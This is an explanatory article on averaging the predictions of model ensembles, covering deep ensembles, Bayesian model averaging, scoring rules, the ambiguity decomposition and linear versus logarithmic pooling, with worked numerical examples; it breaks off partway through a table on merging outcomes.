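# Averaging the predictions of several models, and the standard deviation across them as a measure of uncertainty

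## Ensembles and their predictions

An ensemble is a set of machine-learning models that have learned the same task and whose outputs are combined into one. In classification, each model, or member, gives a probability for every possible answer, and users usually average the members' probabilities for each answer. Many users also look at the spread of these probabilities, which the standard deviation across the members measures. A small spread suggests that the training data left little doubt about the case, and a large spread suggests more doubt. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes a typical application from astronomy, in which several networks of the same design sort candidate detections in telescope images into real objects and artefacts. The average of their probabilities serves as the prediction,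 and the standard deviation as its uncertainty.

### Probabilistic classifiers

A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph or a patient's record, to one of K classes. A probabilistic classifier returns a probability for each class, and the K probabilities sum to one. In *probly*, a software package and benchmark for uncertainty methods, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) define such a classifier as a function from inputs to probability distributions over outcomes. The function approximates a true conditional distribution, which nobody observes directly.

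A neural network computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For example, logits of 2 for "yes" and 0 for "no" become e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88, and 0.12. For a yes/no question, a probability p can be converted back to a logit by taking its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which is about 2 for a probability of 0.88.

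In an ensemble of M members, p_m is the probability that member m gives to "yes". When there are several classes, p_mk is the probability it gives to class k. The ensemble mean is p̄ = (p_1 + … + p_M)/M, which statisticians also call the mixture or the linear pool.

### Judging a probability

A single outcome cannot show whether a forecast of 70% was right, so one has to judge probabilities over many cases. A forecaster is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, give the example of a fully calibrated language model that assigns 70% to a next word: that word comes next in 70% of the contexts where the model made that exact prediction. They also point out that a model can be perfectly calibrated but useless if it ignores the context and always predicts each word's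 overall frequency in the language.

Scoring rules are stricter, because they penalise each forecast according to what actually happened. The log loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A forecast of 0.9 for "yes" costs 0.105 if the answer is yes and 2.303 if it is no. The Brier score is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0, and the same forecast costs 0.01 or 0.81. (With more classes, one averages the squared differences over the classes. Some authors sum them instead, which doubles every two-class score.)

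The log loss and the Brier score are both proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the lowest penalty on average by stating the true probability. If the true probability is 0.7, stating 0.9 instead of 0.7 raises the expected log loss from 0.611 to 0.765 and the expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.25. Softmax cross-entropy, the ordinary training loss for classifiers, is the same as the log loss. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) observe in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* that many common networks therefore already learn from a proper scoring rule.

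Entropy measures how undecided a single distribution is, and it can be calculated without knowing the outcome. The formula is H = −Σ p_k ln p_k. A forecast of 0.5 has entropy 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2), a forecast of 0.9 has 0.325, and a certain forecast has zero. Entropy is also the log loss a forecaster should expect if the stated probabilities are true, which is why the forecast of 0.7 above had an expected log loss of 0.611.

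### Chance and ignorance

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) uses two coins to show what a single probability leaves out. You know the first coin is fair but know nothing about the second, so you treat every bias from 0 to 1 as equally plausible for it. The probability of heads is 0.5 for both coins, by assumption for the first and as the average over all possible biases for the second, so their entropies are also equal. If each coin then lands heads in eight of ten tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is still 0.5 for the fair coin, but Bayes' rule raises it to (8 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 0.75, for the other. After some thousands of tosses, the second coin's probability will be close to its real bias.

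Aleatoric uncertainty is the part that would remain if the right model were known, because the outcome itself varies. The fair coin has only this kind. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model is right, and more data or knowledge could in principle reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman also give a purely epistemic example, the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili might say fifty-fifty, but no chance is involved and a dictionary gives the answer. Some authors, such as Valdenegro-Toro (2026) in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, use the plainer names "data uncertainty" and "model uncertainty".

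The distinction matters when someone has options beyond a forced decision. A doctor can order another test or refer the patient to a colleague, and a laboratory can choose which samples to label next. In such cases, it helps to know whether further information would change the forecast. The distinction may not matter to someone who only has to bet on the next toss. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that Bayesians often make this argument, and accept it for forced decisions.

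Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends on what the inputs record and which models are under consideration. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example of two classes that overlap when the data contain one measurement per case, so that even the best model must guess in the overlap. Adding a second measurement separates the classes completely. A model can then learn what had looked like chance, though it needs more data to do so.

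### Ways of getting several models

Many settings of a network's weights will usually fit a finite training set about equally well but give different predictions on new inputs. An ensemble collects a few of these settings. Ensemble methods differ in what they vary to obtain them.

The simplest way to make the members of an ensemble differ is to change only the random seed. A network starts from random weights and goes through its training examples in random order, so a second run on the same data ends with different weights and, usually, similar accuracy. Networks of the same design trained this way form a deep ensemble. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) obtained ten members for predicting the deformation of a car's bumper beam by running a script with seeds 0 to 9. To explain why so small a change produces useful variety, Gillis and Trappenberg's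 survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), cites 2020 work by Fort and colleagues showing that networks from different seeds settle in separate regions of low loss, with barriers of high loss between them.

Ensemble members can also be trained on different data. Bootstrapping, or bagging, trains each member on its own sample of N examples, drawn with replacement from a training set of N. A given example appears in a sample with probability 1 − (1 − 1/N)^N, which tends to 1 − 1/e as N grows, so each member is trained on only about 63% of the distinct examples. This loss is worthwhile for learning methods that would otherwise return the same model every time. Neural networks already vary from seed to seed, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made them perform worse. Cross-validation also produces several models trained on different portions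 of the data, and practitioners in medical image segmentation often reuse these as an ensemble. *Lost in the Folds* (2026) argues that such ensembles must be distinguished from deep ensembles, because their members' predictions differ partly due to the data each one was not trained on.

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of units at every step, so that no unit comes to depend too heavily on others. It is normally turned off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and passes the same input through the network M times. Each pass drops a different selection of units and returns a different probability. Valdenegro-Toro lists 0.1 to 0.5 as the usual chance of dropping a unit. The resulting networks share one set of trained weights and closely resemble each other, and Gillis and Trappenberg report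 that the method tends to underestimate epistemic uncertainty far from the training data.

Posterior sampling has the firmest theoretical basis. It starts with a prior distribution over the weights and uses Bayes' rule to turn it into a posterior, which weighs each setting of the weights by its prior plausibility and by how well it explains the data. The Bayesian prediction is the average of the predictions from all settings, weighted by the posterior. M random draws from the posterior give M ensemble members, and their plain average estimates that prediction. For all but small networks, the exact posterior cannot be computed. The methods that approximate it most faithfully need a great deal of computation, and those that need less often give results that differ substantially from it. Whether a deep ensemble counts as a rough version of posterior sampling is disputed, though the answer does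 not change how its mean and standard deviation are calculated. Gillis and Trappenberg cite work that treats it as one, while *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) describes it as "hardly accepted as a Bayesian method".

Finally, the members can differ in design. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues pair language models of similar size from two generations of the Qwen family, which differ in training data, training procedure or architecture. Such members need not share the limitations of one design, an advantage that training one design with more seeds cannot provide.

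Most of these options take a lot of compute with large language models, so a common shortcut is to train small add-ons instead of whole models. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) freezes one base model and trains five LoRA adapters (small sets of additional weights) with different seeds, so the five members share nearly all their weights. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested the effect of sharing by having models share the first part of training and then branch off with different data orders. They found that the later the models branched, the less they differed, and concluded that ensembles of adapters are considerably less diverse than separately trained models.

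### The deep-ensemble recipe and its standing

Committees of neural networks are much older than deep learning. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* traces them to Hansen and Salamon, who showed in 1990 that committees outperform their individual members. In a 2016 preprint, published in 2017, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues added the use of such committees to estimate uncertainty, along with a simple recipe. They train M networks, five by default, each with its own random starting weights. Each network trains on the entire training set in its own random order, with a proper scoring rule as the loss. The networks do not interact, so they can all train in parallel. The ensemble's prediction is the equally weighted average of their probabilities.

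The original method also included adversarial training, in which each network learns from additional copies of the examples, altered slightly in a direction that raises its loss. The original paper described this step as optional, and later descriptions mostly omit it. The paper also gave an early caution about the common heuristic of training networks to output a single number and using the variance across networks as the uncertainty. On a toy regression problem with 20 training points, this did worse than training the networks to output a variance of their own.

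By 2026 the method has become the standard of comparison, and Gillis and Trappenberg call it the "de facto gold standard" of the field because it beat approximate Bayesian methods in several independent benchmarks on accuracy, calibration and detecting out-of-distribution inputs (inputs unlike the training data). They caution that the lead narrows once the individual members are well calibrated, and that much of it requires M times the training computation, so a fair comparison would hold computation equal.

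Newer results are also mixed, and the case for using five networks instead of one depends a good deal on the purpose. Hofman and colleagues tested many methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with three runs of each. The deep ensemble clearly beat a single network at picking out images from unfamiliar collections, but the single network was highly competitive at selective prediction, where the system answers only the cases with low uncertainty and defers the rest.

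The most common objection to ensembles is that they require too many resources. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* calls deep ensembles promising but not scalable, since keeping more than a few copies of a model with billions of parameters in memory is unrealistic. That may be too pessimistic, because Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared ensembles with single larger models at the same total number of parameters and found that ensembles become more competitive as the scale grows.

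### Five members, four inputs

A small example makes the rest easier to follow. Five members each give the probability of "yes" on four inputs, A to D.

| Input | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 | Member 5 | Ensemble mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
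| D | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

On C, all five members give "yes" a low probability. The probabilities span only nine percentage points, but the highest is ten times the lowest, which could matter a great deal if "yes" means a rare disease.

The other three inputs, A, B and D, all have a mean of 0.5, so someone who sees only the mean can't tell them apart. On A, all five members predict 0.5, much as one would for the coin known to be fair. On B, one member predicts 0.1, another predicts 0.9, and only one predicts 0.5. This is closer to the coin of unknown bias, because if one of the five is right, finding out which could move the forecast as far as 0.1 or 0.9. On D, finding out would move it by 0.1 at most. The comparison with the coins is only partial, however, because five networks can also all predict 0.5 through a shared mistake, and their predictions can differ because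 of randomness in training.

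## Why the members' probabilities are averaged

Two independent arguments support averaging the members' probabilities. The first treats the members as rival hypotheses and uses the rules of probability to show that someone who does not know which one is true should forecast the average. This is a strong justification if its premises hold, but trained networks meet them only roughly. The second argument shows only that the average forecast's log loss and Brier score are never higher than the members' mean scores, but this weaker conclusion is much safer because it assumes nothing about where the members came from.

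### Averaging over hypotheses

Suppose that exactly one of several hypotheses is true, and that a forecaster has a credence (a degree of belief expressed as a probability) in each. Each hypothesis implies some probability of "yes" for the input in question. By the law of total probability, the forecast is the sum of these probabilities, each multiplied by the credence in its hypothesis. If the five members on input B (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9) are the hypotheses and each has a credence of 1/5, the products are 0.02, 0.06, 0.10, 0.14 and 0.18, which add up to the ensemble mean, 0.5. Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the same calculation as a random draw in two stages. The first stage selects a hypothesis, the second selects the outcome with the probability that hypothesis implies, and the mean is the overall chance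 of "yes".

For a neural network, the hypotheses are the possible settings w of its weights, and the credences after seeing the training data D are the posterior p(w | D). Since there are infinitely many settings, the sum becomes an integral:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Statisticians call this step marginalisation and its result a Bayesian model average. The standard tutorial is *Bayesian model averaging* by Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues (1999). The equation is undisputed. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (Wilson and Izmailov, 2020) calls it "simply the sum and product rules of probability".

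With M draws w_1, …, w_M from the posterior as members, the ensemble mean estimates the integral:

p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/M) Σ p(y | x, w_m)

This Monte Carlo estimate is right on average for any number of draws M. Its typical error is proportional to 1/√M, so quadrupling the draws halves the error.

The mean is enough to forecast one outcome, but not to forecast several outcomes together when they depend on the same unknown hypothesis. For example, two separate cases might both look exactly like input B. If a hypothesis gives each of them a probability p of "yes", and the two outcomes are otherwise unrelated, the probability of "yes" both times under that hypothesis is p². The average of p² over the five members is 0.33, but the square of the mean is 0.25. The difference of 0.08 is the variance of the five probabilities, which can't be calculated from the mean alone.

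The argument therefore has three premises: one of the hypotheses is true, the weights are the forecaster's credences, and the members are drawn at random according to those credences. Each premise is open to doubt for deep ensembles.

### Trained networks are not posterior draws

Different seeds lead training to different regions of low loss, but nothing in the procedure makes the share of networks that reach a region match that region's posterior probability.

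*Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (Hoffmann and Elster, 2021) sets out the assumptions under which a deep ensemble is approximate Bayesian inference in regression, where the networks predict a number. It starts with a normal prior that favours weights near zero. Finding the most probable weights is then the same as minimising the usual loss plus a penalty on large weights, which many practitioners already add. Each trained network is therefore at a local peak of the posterior. If one replaces the posterior with M spikes of equal probability, one at each of these peaks, the integral over the posterior becomes the plain average that deep ensembles use.

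Hoffmann and Elster call this a crude approximation. A real posterior has some width around each peak, and ignoring it can make the epistemic uncertainty look much too small. They improve the approximation by replacing each spike with a normal distribution, whose width they calculate after training. When only the weights of the last layer vary, this increases the epistemic uncertainty without changing the mean prediction. The result does not carry over fully to classifiers, because softmax is not linear and symmetric variation in the logit of a yes/no question therefore pulls the average probability towards 0.5.

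Equal weights also don't depend on how well each member fits the data. Shaker and Hüllermeier (2021), in *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification*, instead give all members the same prior probability and then weight each by its likelihood, which is the probability it gives to the training data. Very small differences in fit then produce very large differences in weight. Suppose two members have average log losses of 0.100 and 0.101 on 10,000 training examples. Their total log losses differ by 10, so the better member gets e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times the weight of the other, and the weighted average is practically the same as the better member's prediction.

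Whether to weight the members by their likelihoods depends on what they represent. If they are the only hypotheses under consideration, these weights follow from Bayes' rule. If they are draws from the posterior, equal weights are correct, because settings that fit the data well already appear more often among the draws, and weighting by likelihood would count the data twice. Shaker and Hüllermeier describe their members as a posterior sample but still apply the likelihood, which mixes the two views. In practice, likelihood weights also suit large networks poorly, because a large network can nearly memorise its training set, and a slightly better fit to memorised examples is weak evidence of better predictions on new ones.

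### When no hypothesis is true

The most serious problem is the premise that one hypothesis is true. In *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017) distinguish three situations. The true process may be one of the candidate models, though nobody knows which. It may not be a candidate but be known well enough to write down, with the candidates serving as convenient substitutes. Or it may not be a candidate and be too complicated to specify. They consider Bayesian model averaging appropriate only in the first situation, which few people would claim applies to networks that classify photographs or patients.

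With more data, the Bayesian weights normally concentrate on a single model, even if every model on the list is wrong. This is the model with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, which is the expected extra log loss from using that model's probabilities instead of the true ones. *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination* (Minka, 2002) attributes this to the method's assumption that exactly one hypothesis generated all the data. The weights are spread across hypotheses only because the data are too limited to distinguish between them, so Minka calls the procedure "soft model selection".

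Minka's example has points in a plane and three overlapping circles. A point belongs to class "o" if it lies inside at least two of the circles, and to class "x" otherwise. Each of the three hypotheses uses one circle and predicts "o" inside it. All three are wrong, yet an equal vote among them classifies every point correctly. Bayesian model averaging starts near this equal vote but moves away from it as the training set grows, because one circle fits slightly better than the others, so its accuracy on test points falls. The same would happen with hypotheses whose error rates were 20% and 19.99%, since all the weight would eventually go to the second.

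The selection can also be unstable. *Beyond Bayesian Model Averaging over Paths in Probabilistic Programs with Stochastic Support* (2023) notes that a fresh data set from the same source can drastically change which model the weights settle on. Yao and colleagues add that the weights depend heavily on details of the prior that hardly affect predictions. In their example, a model has one parameter, which probably lies between −1 and 1, and a normal prior with a scale of 10. Widening the scale to 100 or 1,000 leaves the prior practically flat over the plausible range but divides the model's posterior probability by about 10 or 100.

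Minka suggests assuming instead that some weighted combination of the models generated the data, and averaging over the possible combinations. In the circle example, this converges on the equal vote. Yao and colleagues recommend a related method called stacking. It predicts each training example with models fitted to all the others, then picks the weights that give the mixture the best average score on those predictions. With enough data, stacking finds the mixture closest to the truth, whereas Bayesian averaging finds the closest single model.

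Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used Minka's distinction to explain their own method, deep ensembles. They described it as a way of combining models into a more powerful one, and expected it to do better than Bayesian averaging when the true model is not among the candidates. On that view, the equal weights don't have to be justified as degrees of belief in the models, but the law of total probability no longer justifies them either.

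### The Bayesian reply

Wilson and Izmailov reject the contrast between deep ensembles and Bayesian inference. They point out that ordinary training already approximates the integral, by putting all the posterior's weight on one setting of the parameters. A deep ensemble uses several settings from separate regions of low loss. Many draws from a single region can add much less, since they may represent nearly the same function. They therefore treat the task as numerical integration, for which the points need not be draws from the posterior. In their experiments, deep ensembles could come closer to the exact Bayesian prediction than standard Bayesian approximations did. Averaging over more settings within each region improved the results further.

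They also address the worry that no hypothesis is true. A model class should be flexible enough to contain a function close to the truth, and the posterior can then concentrate on one function without harm. In any case, networks often have millions of weights and only thousands of training examples, so many different functions remain consistent with the data. The collapse Minka describes is a greater danger with a few rigid models than with one large class of networks.

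This argument is a good defence of the mean as an approximation, but the Monte Carlo guarantee no longer applies. Each application needs experiments to show whether five trained networks approximate the integral well. The argument is a weaker defence of the spread, because a set of points can give roughly the right integral without having the posterior's variance.

Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*, raise a different objection. The averaged prediction generally differs from the true model's, and it may not match the prediction of any plausible model. For example, if one of two equally credible hypotheses is true, and they give probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, the mean of 0.5 is certainly not the true probability. The objection is to using the mean in place of the true probability when measuring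 uncertainty. It would fail as an objection to forecasting the mean, because a forecaster who cannot tell which hypothesis is true still has to state one number, and would be claiming knowledge they lack by stating either 0.1 or 0.9.

### Why averaging lowers the loss

The argument from accuracy needs neither a prior nor a true hypothesis. It uses only the shape of the loss. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. The log loss −ln p and the squared error (1 − p)² are both convex in the probability p of the actual outcome. For a convex function, the value at an average is at most the average of the values, a fact known as Jensen's inequality. Writing L for the loss,

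L(p̄) ≤ (1/M) Σ L(p_m) ≤ the highest L(p_m)

This holds for every input and every outcome, so it also holds for averages over a whole test set. If the answer on input B is "yes", the losses are as follows.

| Forecast | Probability of "yes" | Squared error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 2.303 |
| Member 2 | 0.3 | 0.49 | 1.204 |
| Member 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.693 |
| Member 4 | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.357 |
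| Member 5 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.105 |
| Average of the members' losses | | 0.33 | 0.932 |
| Ensemble mean | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.693 |

The gain arises because both losses increase more for a confident mistake than they decrease for an equally confident correct prediction. Member 1's log loss is 1.609 higher than that of a 0.5 forecast, while member 5's is only 0.588 lower. Averaging the probabilities before computing the loss reduces the effect of member 1's mistake.

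The convexity argument works for any fixed weights, not just equal ones, because the loss of the weighted mean is at most the weighted average of the members' losses. It also works for averaging logits, since the log loss is convex in the logits too. Of the two arguments, only the one from total probability specifically requires averaging probabilities.

### The ambiguity decomposition

For squared error, the gain from averaging has an exact and simple formula, which Krogh and Vedelsby (1994) derived in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*. Let y be 1 if the outcome is "yes" and 0 if it is "no". One splits each member's error into the error of the mean and the member's distance from the mean:

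(y − p_m)² = (y − p̄)² + 2(y − p̄)(p̄ − p_m) + (p̄ − p_m)²

Now take the average over the members. The first term on the right is the same for all of them. The middle term vanishes, because the distances from the mean add up to zero. This leaves

(1/M) Σ (y − p_m)² = (y − p̄)² + (1/M) Σ (p_m − p̄)²

So the members' average loss equals the loss of their mean prediction plus the variance across the members. Krogh and Vedelsby call this variance the ambiguity. On input B, it is (0.16 + 0.04 + 0 + 0.04 + 0.16)/5 = 0.08, the difference between 0.33 and 0.25 in the table. With several classes, the equation holds for each class separately.

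The ambiguity does not depend on the outcome y, so one can calculate in advance how much averaging will reduce the squared error. With the ordinary mean, the reduction in log loss does depend on the outcome. On input C, where the members give 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.10, averaging reduces the squared error by 0.001 whatever the outcome, but it reduces the log loss by 0.290 if the answer is "yes" and by only 0.0006 if it is "no". *Combining Predictors* derives a decomposition for the log loss with a gain that does not depend on the outcome, but for the logarithmic pool, which averages log-probabilities.

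Krogh and Vedelsby concluded from their equation that members should be accurate but should also disagree, since averaging identical networks is no better than using one. Increasing the disagreement without making the members worse is hard. Krogh and Vedelsby trained five small networks to imitate a square wave from 200 examples, withholding a different set of examples from each network. Withholding 40 examples per network did not make the ensemble more accurate than withholding none, and in other set-ups withholding examples sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. The greater disagreement roughly offset the loss of training data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues later found that bagging hurt deep ensembles, which is consistent with this result.

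The equation also implies that the members' average squared error is at least as large as the ambiguity, because the squared error of the mean cannot be negative. So when the members disagree strongly on an input, their average squared error on it must be large. Krogh and Vedelsby used this to choose training data. They repeatedly picked the input with the most disagreement from 800 random ones and added it, with its correct value, to the training set. Their ensemble learned the square wave from fewer examples this way than when the examples were chosen at random. They note that agreement does not show that the error is small, because networks can agree on a wrong answer.

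### The forecast with the lowest expected loss

Beating the average member is a low bar, and some other forecast might beat the mean. To ask which single number is best, one has to assume something about the truth. Suppose that the true probability is one of the members' probabilities, each equally likely to be the right one. The overall chance of "yes" is then p̄, and a forecast of q has an expected squared error of

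p̄(1 − q)² + (1 − p̄)q²

The derivative of the expected squared error with respect to the forecast q is 2(q − p̄), which is zero only when q equals the mean, p̄. The expected log loss, −p̄ ln q − (1 − p̄) ln(1 − q), has the derivative (q − p̄)/(q(1 − q)), so its minimum is also at q = p̄. On input B, where p̄ = 0.5, a forecast of 0.7 instead of 0.5 would raise the expected squared error from 0.25 to 0.29 and the expected log loss from 0.693 to 0.780.

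The result extends to every proper scoring rule, because the members affect the expected loss only through p̄, and under a proper scoring rule the expected loss is lowest when the forecast equals the actual chance of the outcome. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2024) also considers a forecaster who picks a member at random and states its probability. Under the same assumption about the truth, this forecaster's expected squared error on input B is 0.33.

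The assumption repeats the premises of the first argument, that one of the members is correct and that each is equally likely to be the correct one. If all five networks share a mistake, the best forecast may lie outside the range of their predictions, in which case no average with positive weights can equal it.

### Limits of the guarantee

Convexity guarantees that the mean's loss is no higher than the members' average loss, but the best member can still do better than the mean. If the answer on input B is "yes", member 5 has a squared error of 0.01, far below the mean's 0.25. Exploiting this difference requires knowing beforehand which member is best, and networks that differ only in their seeds are usually about equally good. The difference matters more when the members vary in quality. If one member gives the actual outcome a probability of 0.9 on every input and four others always give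 it 0.5, the mean is 0.58, and its log loss of 0.545 is about five times the good member's 0.105.

In such cases, unequal weights are better. Krogh and Vedelsby estimated each network's error from the examples withheld from it, and the disagreements between networks from unlabeled inputs. They then chose the weights that gave the ensemble the lowest estimated error. A network's best weight can be zero if the network predicts poorly or mostly repeats the others' predictions. The chosen weights clearly improved the ensemble on the square wave.

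The guarantee also fails for classification accuracy. A wrong classification counts as one error and a right one as none, however close the probability is to the threshold of 0.5, so the loss jumps there and is not convex. In the following example, the correct answer is "yes" for all three inputs, and a probability above 0.5 counts as "yes".

| Input | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Ensemble mean |
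|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.43 |
| F | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.43 |
| G | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.43 |

Each member is right on two of the three inputs, and a majority vote would have been right on all three, but the mean is wrong on all three. Averaging still improves the convex losses, lowering the log loss from 1.108 for the average member to 0.836 for the mean, and the squared error from 0.377 to 0.321. Averaging can also make the ensemble right when most of its members are wrong. If three members give the true class probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9, two of them are wrong, but the mean is 0.57 and the ensemble is right.

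### Adding more members

Jensen's inequality shows that an ensemble does at least as well as its average member, but not that ten members do better than five. Mattei and Garreau (2023), in *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?*, prove that the larger ensemble does better on average if the loss is convex and the members are exchangeable. Members are exchangeable if their order carries no information, as with networks that differ only in their random seeds. Boosted models are not exchangeable, because each is trained to correct the errors of the ones before it.

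The proof compares an ensemble of K members with the K smaller ensembles made by leaving out one member at a time. The mean prediction of the full ensemble is the average of the smaller ensembles' means, so by convexity its loss is at most their average loss. Since the members are exchangeable, the smaller ensembles all have the same expected loss, so the expected loss with K members is at most that with K − 1. Mattei and Garreau trace the theorem to 1965 work by Marshall and Proschan that was not about ensembles.

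For squared error one can say how much each member helps. Let p_∞ be the mean of an infinitely large ensemble and σ² the variance of the individual members around it. With independently seeded members, the expected squared error of M of them is

(y − p_∞)² + σ²/M

Averaging five members removes 80% of the error that averaging can remove, and averaging ten removes 90%. The other part, (y − p_∞)², stays however many networks one trains, because it comes from errors shared by all networks trained with the same recipe. Mattei and Garreau prove a more general result for losses that curve upwards by at least some minimum amount everywhere. The K-th member lowers the expected loss by at least a constant times (1 − ρ)σ²/(K(K − 1)), where ρ is the correlation between members, so the guaranteed reduction is small when members are highly correlated.

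Adding a member can do harm if it breaks the symmetry. Mattei and Garreau consider two independent members and a third that is an exact copy of the first. The copy gives the first member two thirds of the weight, which raises the part of the squared error due to the members' variance from σ²/2 to 5σ²/9. The theorem also concerns averages over the random choice of members, so a particular new member can make a particular forecast worse. If a sixth member gives 0.1 on input B and the answer is "yes", the mean drops to 0.43 and its squared error rises from 0.25 to 0.32.

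Accuracy follows a different pattern. Mattei and Garreau show that, under some technical conditions, as members are added, the expected classification error on an input eventually keeps falling if an infinitely large ensemble would classify it correctly, and eventually keeps rising if that ensemble would give the true class the lowest probability. Adding members makes the ensemble's prediction vary less, which helps only where the training procedure tends towards the right answer.

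The conditions matter, as Condorcet noticed in 1785 when studying juries. If each juror is right 60% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three is right 64.8% of the time. Two jurors are both right only 36% of the time, so if a tie counts as an error, adding a second juror makes the verdict less likely to be right. If each juror is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time, less often than a single juror.

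Mattei and Garreau observed the contrast between loss and accuracy in a medical task. They trained a small network with dropout on 1,548 images of skin lesions to distinguish melanomas from a harmless kind of growth, then tested Monte Carlo dropout ensembles of increasing size on 443 images. The log loss fell steadily as the ensembles grew, both on the images that a very large ensemble classified correctly and on those it got wrong. Accuracy rose on the first group and fell on the second, with no clear trend over the whole test set.

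## Averaging probabilities or logits, and what each does to calibration

One can average the members' logits instead of their probabilities. The convexity argument applies to both averages, so it gives no reason to prefer either. The two results can differ greatly when one member disagrees strongly with the rest. They also respond differently to merging classes or adding evidence. Neither average is generally calibrated, even if every member is.

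### The linear and the logarithmic pool

The linear pool gives class k the probability Σ w_m p_mk, where the weights w_m are non-negative and sum to one. With equal weights, it is the ensemble mean. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, trace the linear pool to a 1961 paper by Stone, or even to Laplace.

The logarithmic pool replaces the arithmetic mean with a geometric one and then rescales the results so that they sum to one:

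q_k = Π p_mk^(w_m) / Σ_j Π p_mj^(w_m)

Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so this is the same as averaging the log-probabilities, exponentiating and rescaling. Averaging the networks' raw logits gives the same answer, because each network's logits differ from its log-probabilities only by a constant shared by all classes, which the rescaling removes. For a yes/no question, this means averaging the log-odds and converting the result back to a probability.

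On input C, the members' logits are −4.60, −3.89, −3.48, −3.18 and −2.20. Their average is −3.47, which corresponds to a probability of 0.030, whereas averaging the members' probabilities gives 0.040. The gap grows if the fifth member disagrees more with the others.

| Members' probabilities of "yes" | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.10 | 0.040 | 0.030 |
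| 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.90 | 0.200 | 0.070 |
| 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.999999 | 0.220 | 0.434 |
| 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.0001 | 0.720 | 0.479 |
| 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.000001 | 0.720 | 0.268 |

One member's prediction of 0.90 raises the linear pool to 0.20 but the logarithmic pool only to 0.07. The prediction is very far from the other four on the probability scale, but its logit is 2.2, and the other four logits, between −3.2 and −4.6, easily outweigh it.

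The order reverses when the dissenter is nearly certain. One member in five can move the linear pool by at most 0.2, but logits have no limit. A probability of one in a million has a logit of −13.8, which outweighs four members with logits of 2.2. A single member can therefore make an outcome unlikely in the logarithmic pool even when all the others give it a high probability. If a member gives an outcome a probability of exactly zero, the logarithmic pool does too. Dietrich and List exclude zeros from its definition because, if every outcome had a zero from some member, the pooled values would all be zero and could not be rescaled to sum to one. Softmax never returns an exact zero, but an overconfident network can come close enough to have the same effect.

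The linear pool works somewhat like insurance against a rare outcome. On input C, the logarithmic pool's log loss is 0.011 below the members' average whatever the outcome. The linear pool's log loss is below that average by much more than 0.011 if the answer is "yes", but by almost nothing if it is "no". The linear pool has the slightly lower expected loss if the true probability of "yes" is 0.04, and the logarithmic pool has the lower expected loss if it is 0.03.

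When the members nearly agree, the linear and logarithmic pools give nearly the same probability. If the members' logits have variance v and the logarithmic pool gives probability q, the linear pool differs from q by about ½q(1 − q)(1 − 2q)v. When q is 0.9 and the logits have a standard deviation of 0.5, the two pools differ by less than 0.01.

### Merging outcomes

Statisticians and philosophers have compared the pools by which general requirements each one meets. Genest and Zidek wrote the classic review in 1986. One requirement concerns merging outcomes, which matters, for example, when a photograph has three possible labels.

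| | Dog | Wolf | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Member 2 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| Linear pool | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
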